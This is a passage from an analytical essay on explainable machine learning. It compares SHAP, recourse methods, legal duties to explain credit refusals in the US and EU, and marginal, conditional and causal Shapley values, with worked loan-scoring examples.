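Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants could write their own code, and afterwards they answered ten questions about the model's outputs. Novices got 81% right and experts 74%, but with so few people and such varied scores, this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups were highly confident, at about 6 out of 7.

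Novices tended to treat SHAP's charts as the truth about the data and built stories around them, while experts started from their own hypotheses and often set SHAP aside. But several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two saw that the charts could help them find those problems.

Some experts also did not know what the numbers meant. One asked whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. It is not, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows how wrong someone's conclusions could be if they treated it as one.

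The study confirms that data scientists still over-trust and misread SHAP six years after Kaur and colleagues' experiments, and finds that distrust can also cause mistakes. It does not test whether SHAP improves their work, because every participant had access to it. The results also suggest that one display may not suit everyone, since experts preferred dense charts and tables that let them draw their own conclusions, while novices found these cluttered and preferred simple bars.

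### Low fidelity, poor fit or misreading

Low fidelity is hard to rule out in the fraud experiments. The three methods often highlighted different inputs, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only about a quarter of theirs, but both could be right about the model, as with the rival lender's two explanations. TreeSHAP is more useful evidence because it calculates its values from the trees themselves instead of estimating them from a sample of queries. Analysts still did no better with it than with random inputs, so a more faithful attribution would probably not have helped them much. However, showing only six of the 111 inputs leaves out part of any attribution.

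Poor fit to the task is a bigger factor. The analyst has to decide whether an order is fraudulent, while an attribution explains why the model gave the order its score. She reviews only the orders the model is unsure about, and she can already see their details, so a list of six inputs gives her more to read and perhaps no new information.

Another problem with LIME was that one input appeared in 90% of its explanations. An analyst can't use an input that is almost always listed to tell one order from another. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which used simulated users, suggests this may be why LIME's explanations of fraudulent orders matched the relevant features less well than those of TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. However, the differences were small and the margins of error overlapped.

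In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the analysts asked for information missing from the explanations, such as how the highlighted inputs related to their team's past decisions and how accurate the explanations had been on earlier orders. They also said that managers often change an analyst's goals depending on the client and the time of year. Around Black Friday, for instance, managers may expect a different speed. Nobody could obtain this information by querying the fraud model.

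The fraud analysts do not seem to have badly misread the explanations, since they rated the information they had as much worse when the explanation contained random or irrelevant inputs. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey were much less discerning about the rearranged charts. Better charts and training might therefore help data scientists, but would probably not help the fraud analysts much unless the explanations also contained different information.

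### Predicting recovery of consciousness

Nyrup and Robinson discuss a medical case that shows poor fit with almost no problem of fidelity. Song and co-authors built a model to predict whether patients with brain injuries at a military hospital in Beijing would recover consciousness within a year. It was 88% accurate on new patients, including some from a hospital in Guangzhou. Families could legally withdraw life support if doctors scored a patient below 7 on a 23-point scale of consciousness. Eight patients in the test data recovered despite scoring below 7, and the model had predicted seven of these recoveries.

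Song and co-authors claim that the model has "good interpretability" and can reassure doctors and scientists about its predictors. It is a weighted sum of nine inputs: the patient's age, the cause of the injury, the time since it happened, and brain-scan measurements of activity in certain regions and the connections between them. Anyone can read the weights, so there is no surrogate that might fail to match the model. A general method such as SHAP could only present the same nine weights in another form.

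The list works well for scientists. One of the strongest predictors involves the default mode network, a group of brain regions that are most active at rest, and its connections to regions that control deliberate action. Earlier studies had linked these connections to consciousness, so neuroscientists can compare the model with other research and work out what its correlations might imply. Nyrup and Robinson judge the model highly explainable for this purpose.

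Suppose a doctor must decide whether to use the model at a new hospital, where the patients differ from those in Beijing and there is no time to test the model on them. She has the harder task of judging whether the same correlations will hold. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and inflammation can all affect activity in the default mode network, and any of these may be more common at her hospital. She can use the list to see which brain measurements to worry about, but neuroscientists cannot yet tell her whether the differences between the hospitals would make the predictions unreliable.

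A doctor treating patients has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is also associated with recovery. The model gives one patient a score of 18, but her blood test is negative. Another patient gets 13 and tests positive. Which patient should have priority for treatment depends partly on whether the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures. A positive test adds much more if the enzyme comes from a separate process, because otherwise it mostly repeats information already in the score. Doctors cannot tell from the nine weights where the enzyme comes from. Nyrup and Robinson add that doctors need practical experience of using the model alongside their own judgement.

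Nyrup and Robinson's definition of explainability can be used to work out what relatives could learn from the list, though Nyrup and Robinson do not do this themselves. Relatives could see that the patient's age and the cause of the injury counted, and they could correct a mistake in either. If they have to decide about life support, they also need to know how often the model is wrong about similar patients. The weights do not contain that information, so a doctor would have to tell them about the test results, including the patient who recovered although the model had predicted otherwise.

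## Methods built for one purpose and used on many models

Amarasinghe and colleagues called for methods built for specific uses, and such methods can still be model-agnostic. For example, a program that tells refused loan applicants how to get approved only has to submit altered applications to the lender's model and record which ones pass. This works whether the model is a weighted sum, decision trees or a neural network.

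TreeSHAP works only on decision trees, but it computes exact Shapley values without querying every coalition of features. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got the same values every time, while Kernel SHAP's estimates for an unchanged model varied slightly. Like Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP doesn't take facts about the reader as input.

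Some methods serve one purpose and work on one type of model. Ustun, Spangher and Liu's *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019) is about telling people how to get a different decision from a model that uses a weighted sum.

### Recourse as a search for the cheapest change

The idea of recourse grew out of counterfactual explanations. For Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the ideal counterfactual changes a person's data as little as possible while still changing the outcome. A recourse method also requires that the person could actually make the change:

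minimise cost(a) subject to f(x + a) ≥ 20 and a in A.

Here x is the current application, a is a list of changes to it, and A is the set of changes this applicant could make. The number 20 is the invented lender's approval threshold.

The first lender scores applicants by 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years in job. Our applicant, with an income of 40, debts of 15 and 2 years in the job, scores 9 and is 11 points short. To make up the gap by changing only one thing, she could cut her debt from 15 to 4, raise her income from 40 to 62, or wait until she has been in the job for 7.5 years.

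Suppose she needs the loan soon, so her time in the job is effectively fixed, and her employer will pay her at most 44. The raise would give her 2 points. She has to get the other 9 by reducing her debt to 6.

Whether she should ask for the raise depends on the cost function, which measures how hard each change is. Two thousand of extra income gains her as many points as repaying one thousand of debt. If an extra thousand in pay is less than half as hard to get as a thousand in repayments, the easiest plan is to take the full raise and repay 9 thousand. Otherwise she should leave her income alone and repay 11 thousand. When the model is a weighted sum and the costs of the changes add up, the easiest plan always starts with the change that gains the most points for its difficulty, and moves on to the next only when the first reaches its limit.

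A program can find the plan without seeing the lender's weights. In whole thousands, the applicant has five possible incomes (40 to 44) and sixteen possible debts (15 down to 0), which makes 80 possible applications. The program submits them from lowest cost to highest and stops at the first approval.

The same program, with the same limits, also works on the rival lender's model, which scores income × years in job ÷ 10. All 80 applications fail, because even the strongest, with an income of 44 and 2 years in the job, scores only 8.8. The applicant learns that nothing she can do soon will get her a loan from that lender.

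Real models have too many inputs for a program to try every combination, so practical tools can miss the cheapest change.

### Where the limits and costs come from

The model cannot supply A or the cost function, because it returns a score for an income of 62 whether or not the applicant could ever earn that much. Some limits are common knowledge, such as the fact that people cannot get younger or add a year of job tenure in less than a year. Others, such as the ceiling of 44, are known only to the applicant and her employer.

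Researchers have often used the training data to set how much each change counts. They divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half the applicants fall, and add up the results. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this measures how spread out the applicants are but not how hard a change is for any of them. With different data, one lender could treat a year in the job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another could treat it as equivalent to $10,000.

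The choice can reverse the advice. Our applicant needs either 22,000 more in income or 5.5 more years, and these are equally distant if a year counts as much as 4,000 in income. With the same scoring formula, a lender would advise her to wait if its data made a year count as 3,000, and to earn more if its data made a year count as 5,000.

I think Barocas and colleagues' most damaging point is that inputs are not actions. A person told to increase his income might look for a new job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these affects other inputs too. If our applicant finds a new job that pays 62, as the lender advised, her time in the job drops to zero, her score becomes 31 − 15 + 0 = 16, and the lender refuses her again. If she stays in her current job for two more years instead, an income of 54 is enough, since the extra time is worth 4 points. The advice "raise your income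 to 62" is wrong in both cases, and she may not know that the lender counts time in the job.

Barocas and colleagues find other assumptions that fail in ordinary circumstances. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance will not stay in her current one just to qualify for a loan. Another applicant may prefer to raise her income even when repaying debt would get her approved sooner, because a higher income also improves the rest of her life. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay in her job longer could stay too long. Most methods also assume that the only outcomes are approval and refusal, but an applicant may want a loan only below a certain interest rate, and the changes that get her approved may not get her that rate.

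Lenders also retrain their models, so by the time an applicant has repaid her debts, the lender may be using a different model. Improving the search for counterfactuals could not guarantee that she would get the loan. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and co-authors proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended changes gets the loan.

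Someone who knows the applicant's circumstances can repair many of the other faults, for example by adding a rule that a new job resets the time in the job, or by replacing the statistical costs with the applicant's own. Recourse methods have an advantage over SHAP here, because A and the cost function are explicit parts of the problem that a critic can inspect and argue about. But the lender has to disclose them first, and Barocas and colleagues call for at least that disclosure.

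Barocas and colleagues are less hopeful about the lender's position. To tailor its advice properly, a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, and few people would want it to collect all that. A lender that has to choose which interest rate the advice should aim for could also pick the one that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one that obliges a lawyer to act in a client's best interests, and want researchers to study which changes have worked for earlier applicants.

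Letting the applicant choose from several options would avoid some of the guesswork, and Wachter and colleagues thought that a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. But a varied set can also reveal a lot about the model. From the three single changes above (11 of debt, 22 of income, 5.5 years), an applicant who knows that the lender uses a weighted sum can work out that the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 2, which is the whole formula except for its scale and the threshold. Three answers would reveal far less about a complicated model, but a tool that lets people try as many changes as they like may eventually reveal enough for someone to copy it.

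### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since long before neural networks became a concern, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an application. Barocas and colleagues trace this duty to a wish to teach consumers where their credit status was deficient. Telling people what counted against them serves a different purpose from telling them what to do next, and it requires a different method.

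The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests two ways to choose the principal reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. As before, the average applicant has an income of 60, debts of 10 and 5 years in the job. Suppose that the average for those who only just passed is an income of 46, debts of 7 and 2 years in the job.

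| Factor | Points below all applicants | Points below those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 3 |
| Debt | 5 | 8 |
| Years in job | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 11 |

A lender that gives two reasons for a refusal would cite income and length of employment under one method, and debt and income under the other. Both are legitimate explanations of the same refusal. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method in practice.

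Recourse could give the wrong answer here. The plan for our applicant mentions debt and income but leaves out her time in the job, because she cannot change it soon. Yet when she is compared with all applicants, her time in the job is the second-largest factor against her, and a lender may not omit a principal reason. Barocas and colleagues describe a worse case, in which advice about what is easiest to change could conceal that a decision was based largely on race. The American duty to give reasons is part of an anti-discrimination law, so concealing this would defeat much of the duty's purpose.

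The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on consumer credit, announced that it was withdrawing much of its guidance in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars on credit refusals, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB had told lenders using artificial intelligence in Circular 2023-03 that they could not simply tick reasons on its sample form if those reasons were inaccurate.

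The Act and Regulation B do not depend on these circulars. Under the regulation, telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is still not enough. The official interpretation, which was still on the CFPB's website in August 2026, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that ticks "length of employment" as a reason when its model relied on something else would still fail this requirement, even though the explicit warning about artificial intelligence has gone.

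The duty is also quite undemanding. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The interpretation sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lawful notice could therefore leave our applicant knowing that her debts mattered but not whether to repay 1,000 or 11,000.

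### Contesting a decision in the European Union

European law gives more weight to a third purpose, letting people challenge a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. But a right to an explanation of the decision appears only in a recital, part of the explanatory preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether it existed.

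The EU's Court of Justice largely answered that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court relied on a different provision, the Article 15 right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

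The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This seems to endorse counterfactuals, which, unlike recourse, don't require the change to be feasible. A customer who learns that she would have passed if she were ten years older can't change her age, but she may have good grounds for a complaint. A recourse tool would have filtered out that explanation.

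In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether existing model-agnostic methods meet the GDPR's demands. They designed the study before the ruling. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. In their scenario, a bank uses a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to refuse a customer a loan, correctly in one version and wrongly in the other. The experts were asked to judge the explanations from the position of the bank's legal adviser.

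Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the single refusal. The three were a SHAP chart of that refusal, a set of altered applications that would have been approved (from a method called DiCE), and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for approval (from a method called LORE). The experts found most of the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The chart of the whole model was the least useful because it contained nothing about the customer's own case.

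The experts' opinions of DiCE depended on what the explanation was for. A small majority thought it would help a customer contest the refusal, but most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy", because the customer could improve her position and reapply, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Some experts also wanted a justification, meaning the reasons the bank was entitled to decide as it did, which cannot be obtained by querying the model.

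State and colleagues do not conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. Their experts thought compliance depended on how well an explanation allowed people to use their rights. Only six people judged DiCE and four judged LORE, so a small majority may mean a difference of one or two people. Many complaints also concerned confusing charts and the lack of plain text, which better presentation could fix. Still, lawyers who saw some merit in the method built for recourse did not think it served as a legal justification.

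### What breadth costs and what it buys

Choosing between a general method and a purpose-built one partly means choosing who does the work and when. The table compares Kernel SHAP with a recourse search, which serves one purpose, and with TreeSHAP, which works on one family of models.

| | Kernel SHAP | Recourse search | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design cost | Low for the user, who installs a package and chooses settings | High, since someone must establish limits and costs | Low for the user, once someone has written it for the model family |
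| Upkeep | Review the comparison data | Revise limits and costs as circumstances change | Replace it if the lender changes to another family |
| Reuse | Any model, many questions | Any model, one question | One family, many questions |
| Comparison across models | Contributions to each model's own score | Changes the person would have to make | Only within the family |
| Fit | Depends on the user | Good for recourse if the limits are right | Much the same as Kernel SHAP |

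General methods take little design work partly because they leave some of it to the people who receive the explanations. A lender that installs SHAP in an afternoon has not worked out what its applicants can change, so each applicant has to work it out alone from a list of contributions. If the lender refuses thousands of people a year, it makes sense for the lender to do this work once. A data scientist who wants a quick look at ten candidate models has no such reason and may not yet know what she is looking for, so SHAP's breadth is useful to her.

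Upkeep matters more than it may seem. A recourse tool still works when the model changes, since it needs only the new f, but its limits become outdated when wages fall or the lender starts serving another country. Tools for legal notices must also be updated when the law changes. Within three months in 2025, the EU's highest court said what an explanation must contain and the American regulator withdrew its advice on the same subject. A company operating in both places would have had to review its notices twice, even if its model had not changed.

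### Comparing explanations across models

A general method can explain any number of models in the same format, which seems to make them easy to compare. The two invented lenders, for example, both refuse our applicant, but for different reasons. SHAP ranks income first for the first lender and years in the job first for the rival.

To test how often this happens with real data, Thackshanaramana B trained five models on each of 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. Four were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Thackshanaramana B measured how well the SHAP rankings agreed for each pair of models, using only the test cases on which all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68% on average. On the agreement scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

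Agreement was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. About three-quarters of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three inputs. Among defendants whom two models both rated as likely to reoffend, the leading factor was prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

Thackshanaramana B overstates the models' similarity by calling them "prediction-equivalent". They gave the same yes-or-no answer in the selected cases, but their underlying scores could differ, as could their answers in the other 32% of cases. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the comparison data, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would get identical values. We should expect SHAP values to disagree when different models happen to reach the same decision, so the disagreement does not prove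 that SHAP is unreliable.

The claim that model class drives the disagreement also needs care. In a controlled test, pairs from the same class agreed perfectly, but these were XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed. With default settings, XGBoost makes no random choices that matter here, so the test probably compared each model with a copy of itself. Different kinds of tree model agreed much less, at about 0.6 between XGBoost and a random forest. Pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially 34% of the time, not far below the 40% for linear models paired with trees. The main study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, which could account for part of the gap between same-class and cross-class pairs. On the five datasets where Thackshanaramana B used LIME for every model, that gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

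Even with these reservations, the finding limits what comparing attributions can show. If two models rank the inputs differently, an analyst knows that they work differently, but not which is better or whether the difference matters to the people affected. Thackshanaramana B proposes using the average agreement between several models as a reliability score. Explanations that scored above 0.7 also agreed with a model left out of the calculation 89% of the time, compared with 34% for those that scored below 0.5. The proposal would send such low-scoring cases to a human reviewer instead of giving out any single model's explanation.

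This would be sensible for a scientist trying to learn about the world from a model, since a pattern that appears in only one of five models may be a quirk. It makes much less sense for a refused applicant, because the lender based its decision on one model and never used the other four. American law likewise requires the creditor's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually considered or scored.

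Comparing models is more useful to the applicant before the lender has chosen one. A lender with two equally accurate candidate models could take a sample of people whom both would refuse, run the same recourse search on each model, and count how many people have a feasible route to approval under each. Our applicant has a feasible route under the first formula but not under the rival's. She would care about this difference, which does not appear in the two lists of SHAP values.

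## Adding context through the comparison group and causal knowledge

An analyst can add context to a general method without rebuilding it for one purpose. SHAP needs a set of cases to compare against, and choosing them to suit the question changes what its numbers mean. Newer versions of SHAP also accept information about which inputs cause which others. These changes bring in comparison and domain knowledge, two of the five parts of context.

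### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose the applicant who scored 9 with the first lender wants to know why she scored less than one particular person, r. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, build their account of SHAP from comparisons of this kind. Whenever an input is absent, it takes r's value, so the contributions add up to the gap between the two scores. Merrick and Taly then prove that comparing x with a group amounts to comparing x with each member and averaging the results:

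φ_i(x, D) = the average of φ_i(x, r) over r drawn from D.

D is the reference distribution, meaning the cases in the comparison group and the weight given to each. Explaining a score therefore always means explaining why the case got that score rather than the scores in the group, even if nobody has considered which cases the group contains.

For a weighted sum, each contribution is again a weight times a gap, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write as

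φ_i = β_i × (x_i − μ_i),

where β_i is the weight of input i, x_i is the applicant's value and μ_i is the group's average. The first lender's weights for income, debt and years in the job are 0.5, −1 and 2, and our applicant's values are 40, 15 and 2.

In the earlier examples, the lender's average applicant had an income of 60, debts of 10 and 5 years in the job. Suppose poorer people have since begun to apply, and the averages are now 50, 12 and 5, which gives a score of 23. Our applicant might also ask why the lender refused her when it approved others her age. Suppose the approved young applicants average an income of 56, debts of 10 and 3 years in the job, which gives a score of 24.

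| | Earlier applicants (score 30) | All current applicants (score 23) | Approved young applicants (score 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −5 | −8 |
| Debt | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| Years in job | −6 | −6 | −2 |
| Total | −21 | −14 | −15 |

The main reason is years in the job when the applicant is compared with all current applicants, and income when the comparison is with approved young applicants. The model and the applicant are the same in both columns. The main reason also changed between the first two columns, although the lender had only updated its data and nobody meant to answer a different question.

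Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the comparison group, instead of leaving the choice to the software. If a grading program gives a student's work a B+, they suggest comparing it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the submitted work.

Merrick and Taly tried this on a model of loan defaults at Lending Club, an online lender. The model gave one high-income borrower a 28% risk of default, too high for approval. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 14%, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed almost nothing. When the comparison was with accepted applicants, whose average was 5%, these three contributed 2, 2 and 3 percentage points. Merrick and Taly call the two sets of attributions quite different, but the number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in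 both, at 10 and 11 points. In this case, the choice of group affected the secondary reasons much more than the main one.

Changing the comparison group can also reverse the sign of a contribution. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explain a model that estimates footballers' value. The goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin has a rating of 82 for reflexes. This rating adds most to his estimated value when the comparison group is all players, few of whom are goalkeepers. It adds less when the group is other goalkeepers, and it lowers his estimated value when the group is the most valuable goalkeepers, who have better reflexes than he does.

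To show that a complicated model is not the cause, Woźnica and colleagues use a score of 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. They report that one customer's wages raise the score compared with all customers but lower it compared with those who repaid their loans. Their printed numbers cannot produce this result, because the customer's wages are below average for both repayers and defaulters. Swapping the labels "wages" and "savings" in their description of the customers fixes the problem. Wages then average 25 among defaulters and 75 among repayers, and this customer earns 40. If four-fifths of customers defaulted, the overall average is 35, so this customer's wages contribute about +8 compared with all customers and −58 compared with repayers.

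Woźnica and colleagues recommend the comparison with repayers for a customer who asks how to get a loan. It is the more relevant of the two, but it doesn't fully answer her question. The contributions add up to the gap between her and the average successful customer, and she may not need to close all of that gap. Our applicant is 15 points behind the approved young applicants but only 11 short of approval.

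### What an average can hide

When a model does more than add up its inputs, comparisons with different members of the same group can cancel out. The rival lender's score is income × years in job ÷ 10, and our applicant scores 8. Suppose she asks to be compared with two people who just reached 20. One earns 100 and has 2 years in the job, and the other earns 20 and has 10 years.

| Compared with | Income | Years in job | Total |
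|---|---|---|---|
| Income 100, 2 years | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Income 20, 10 years | +12 | −24 | −12 |
| Average | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Her income accounts for the whole of one gap and works in her favour in the other, although the average makes it look irrelevant.

Merrick and Taly found the same thing in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210, yet it was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They suggest grouping comparison cases that give similar explanations into clusters. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, one person's education contributed about −0.01 on average to the predicted probability, but −0.47 when compared with a cluster containing 2% of the cases and +0.08 when compared with another containing 28%.

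A small sample of comparison cases also makes the estimate less certain. With 100 cases, the hour of the day appeared to contribute −10 rentals, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0 to 5. The SHAP library uses at most 100 cases by default, so even a carefully chosen group can give an unreliable answer unless the analyst raises the limit or reports the uncertainty.

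### Marginal and conditional replacement

After choosing a comparison group, the analyst still has to decide how to draw replacement values from it. Suppose SHAP keeps the applicant's 2 years in the job but leaves out her income. Marginal replacement substitutes incomes from the whole group. Conditional replacement uses only the incomes of people who have also been in the job for about 2 years. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

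Merrick and Taly compare the two with an invented removals company whose model gives every man a score of 1 (hire) and every woman a score of 0 (reject), whether or not they are good lifters. Of past applicants, 50% were men who were good lifters, 40% were men who were not good lifters, and 10% were women who were not good lifters. The average score is therefore 0.9, and an explanation for a man who lifts well has to account for the 0.1 difference between his score and the average.

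Marginal replacement attributes the whole 0.1 to being male, while conditional replacement attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so under conditional replacement, learning that an applicant lifts well already raises his expected score from 0.9 to 1. Whichever fact comes first is credited with the whole increase, and averaging the two orders splits it equally. Someone using conditional replacement to check the company for discrimination would conclude that it cares about lifting as much as about sex.

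Conditional replacement also makes the question "rather than whom?" harder to answer. The comparison group shrinks as inputs are added to the coalition, so the final attributions are not relative to any single group, and Merrick and Taly's averaging result does not apply.

Marginal replacement can create impossible people, like the earlier 19-year-old with 25 years in the job. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives the example of a husband who has never married. The model's output for such people may mean very little.

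Chen and colleagues argue that which version is better depends on the application. If people want to know how a particular model works, the explanation should be "true to the model", which calls for marginal replacement. If they want to learn about the world from the model, it should be "true to the data", which calls for conditional replacement.

They support the second half of this claim with genetic data from patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, and trained a lasso model to predict it. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a group that vary together and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional replacement gives some credit to genes that the lasso had ignored. But marginal values also did better with an elastic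 net, which spreads its weights over related genes, than with the lasso. A scientist can therefore deal with related inputs when she trains the model as well as when she explains it.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults at Lending Club. They ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then replaced as many as ten of them, in ranked order, with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

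Hancox-Li and Kumar object that few real applicants can move one input to the average without changing others, because inputs in credit data are probably closely related. They also think the experiment reflects a habit of putting the model ahead of the people it affects, since Chen and colleagues conclude from it that being true to the model is best for "most applications of explainable AI".

A more basic problem with the experiment is that the marginal ranking was bound to win. Chen and colleagues measured risk in log-odds, and on that scale their model is a weighted sum, so setting an input to its average changes the output by exactly the size of its marginal SHAP value. They more or less say this when they explain the result. The experiment confirms that marginal values describe the model, but it isn't evidence that they help applicants.

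Neither objection makes conditional values a better guide for the applicant. If she improves an input that gets credit only because it is related to another input, the model's output may not change at all. Marginal replacement suits the question of what the lender counted, but she needs knowledge of causes to work out what would happen if she changed something in her life.

An auditor may have good reason to want an explanation that credits inputs the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of inputs to explain, conditional SHAP gave it importance although the model never used it. An auditor could use conditional SHAP in the same way to look for signs that a model relies on race through other inputs, although simpler correlation checks can also find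 this. She should compute marginal values too, because conditional values alone would not tell her whether the model uses race directly, as the removals company example shows.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as still controversial. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests marginal values for models that use few inputs and conditional values where inputs are highly correlated. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two by separating the effect of the model from the effect of relationships among the inputs. Readers who see both parts don't depend on the analyst guessing their question, but they have twice as many numbers to understand.

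### Putting causal knowledge into the average

Conditional replacement takes into account that two inputs are correlated, but not why. Suppose a third lender records income and years in the job but scores applicants only on income, at half a point per thousand. Our applicant scores 20. The average applicant, with an income of 50 thousand and 5 years in the job, scores 25. In the lender's data, each extra year in the job is associated with an extra 2 thousand in income, so people with 2 years in the job earn 44 thousand and score 22 on average.

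With conditional replacement, if years in the job is added first, the expected score falls from 25 to 22, and adding income then lowers it to 20. If income is added first, the expected score falls to 20, and adding years in the job doesn't change it. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −1.5 for years in the job and −3.5 for income.

These numbers would be the same whether long service leads to higher pay, or higher pay persuades people to stay, or some people are simply more able and get both. Frye and colleagues let the analyst use what she knows about this by changing the weights in the Shapley average:

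φ_i = Σ w(π) × [v(inputs up to and including i) − v(inputs before i)].

The sum runs over every order π in which the inputs can join, v is the expected output given the inputs present, and the weights w add up to 1. Ordinary Shapley values give every order the same weight. Asymmetric Shapley values let the weights differ, so an analyst who knows that more years in the job lead to higher income can give all the weight to orders in which years in the job comes first. Years in the job then gets −3 and income gets −2. She can instead favour immediate causes by putting income first, which gives income the whole −5.

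Asymmetric Shapley values give up the symmetry axiom, which requires two inputs to get equal contributions if they add the same amount to every coalition. Frye and colleagues think this axiom is too strict when one input determines another, since we may want to credit only the cause. The other axioms still hold. The contributions add up to the full difference, an input that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero, and the contributions for a weighted combination of models are the same weighted combination of each model's contributions.

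The analyst doesn't need to know every cause. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight inputs, such as education and marital status. One in every 495 possible orders meets this requirement. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, and it accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordinary Shapley values had credited much of this predictive information to those inputs.

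That figure does not measure discrimination. Frye and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which sex may affect a prediction only through inputs that people have accepted as legitimate. Somebody has to decide whether working hours, for instance, are such an input, and this value judgement cannot be derived from a causal ordering.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the ordinary average over orders and change the expected output instead:

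v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the inputs in S to the applicant's values rather than finding people who already have those values. Setting years in the job to 2 lowers expected income to 44 if long service leads to higher pay, but leaves incomes unchanged if ability explains both. All the axioms hold, including symmetry, because the average still gives every order equal weight.

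| Method | Assumption | Years in job | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | 0 | −5 |
| Conditional | None | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Causal | Long service raises pay | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Causal | Ability raises both | 0 | −5 |
| Asymmetric | Long service comes first | −3 | −2 |

Heskes and colleagues also divide each contribution into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other inputs. When long service raises pay, the −1.5 for years in the job is entirely indirect, because the lender does not score years in the job. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so they leave out root causes that act only through other inputs.

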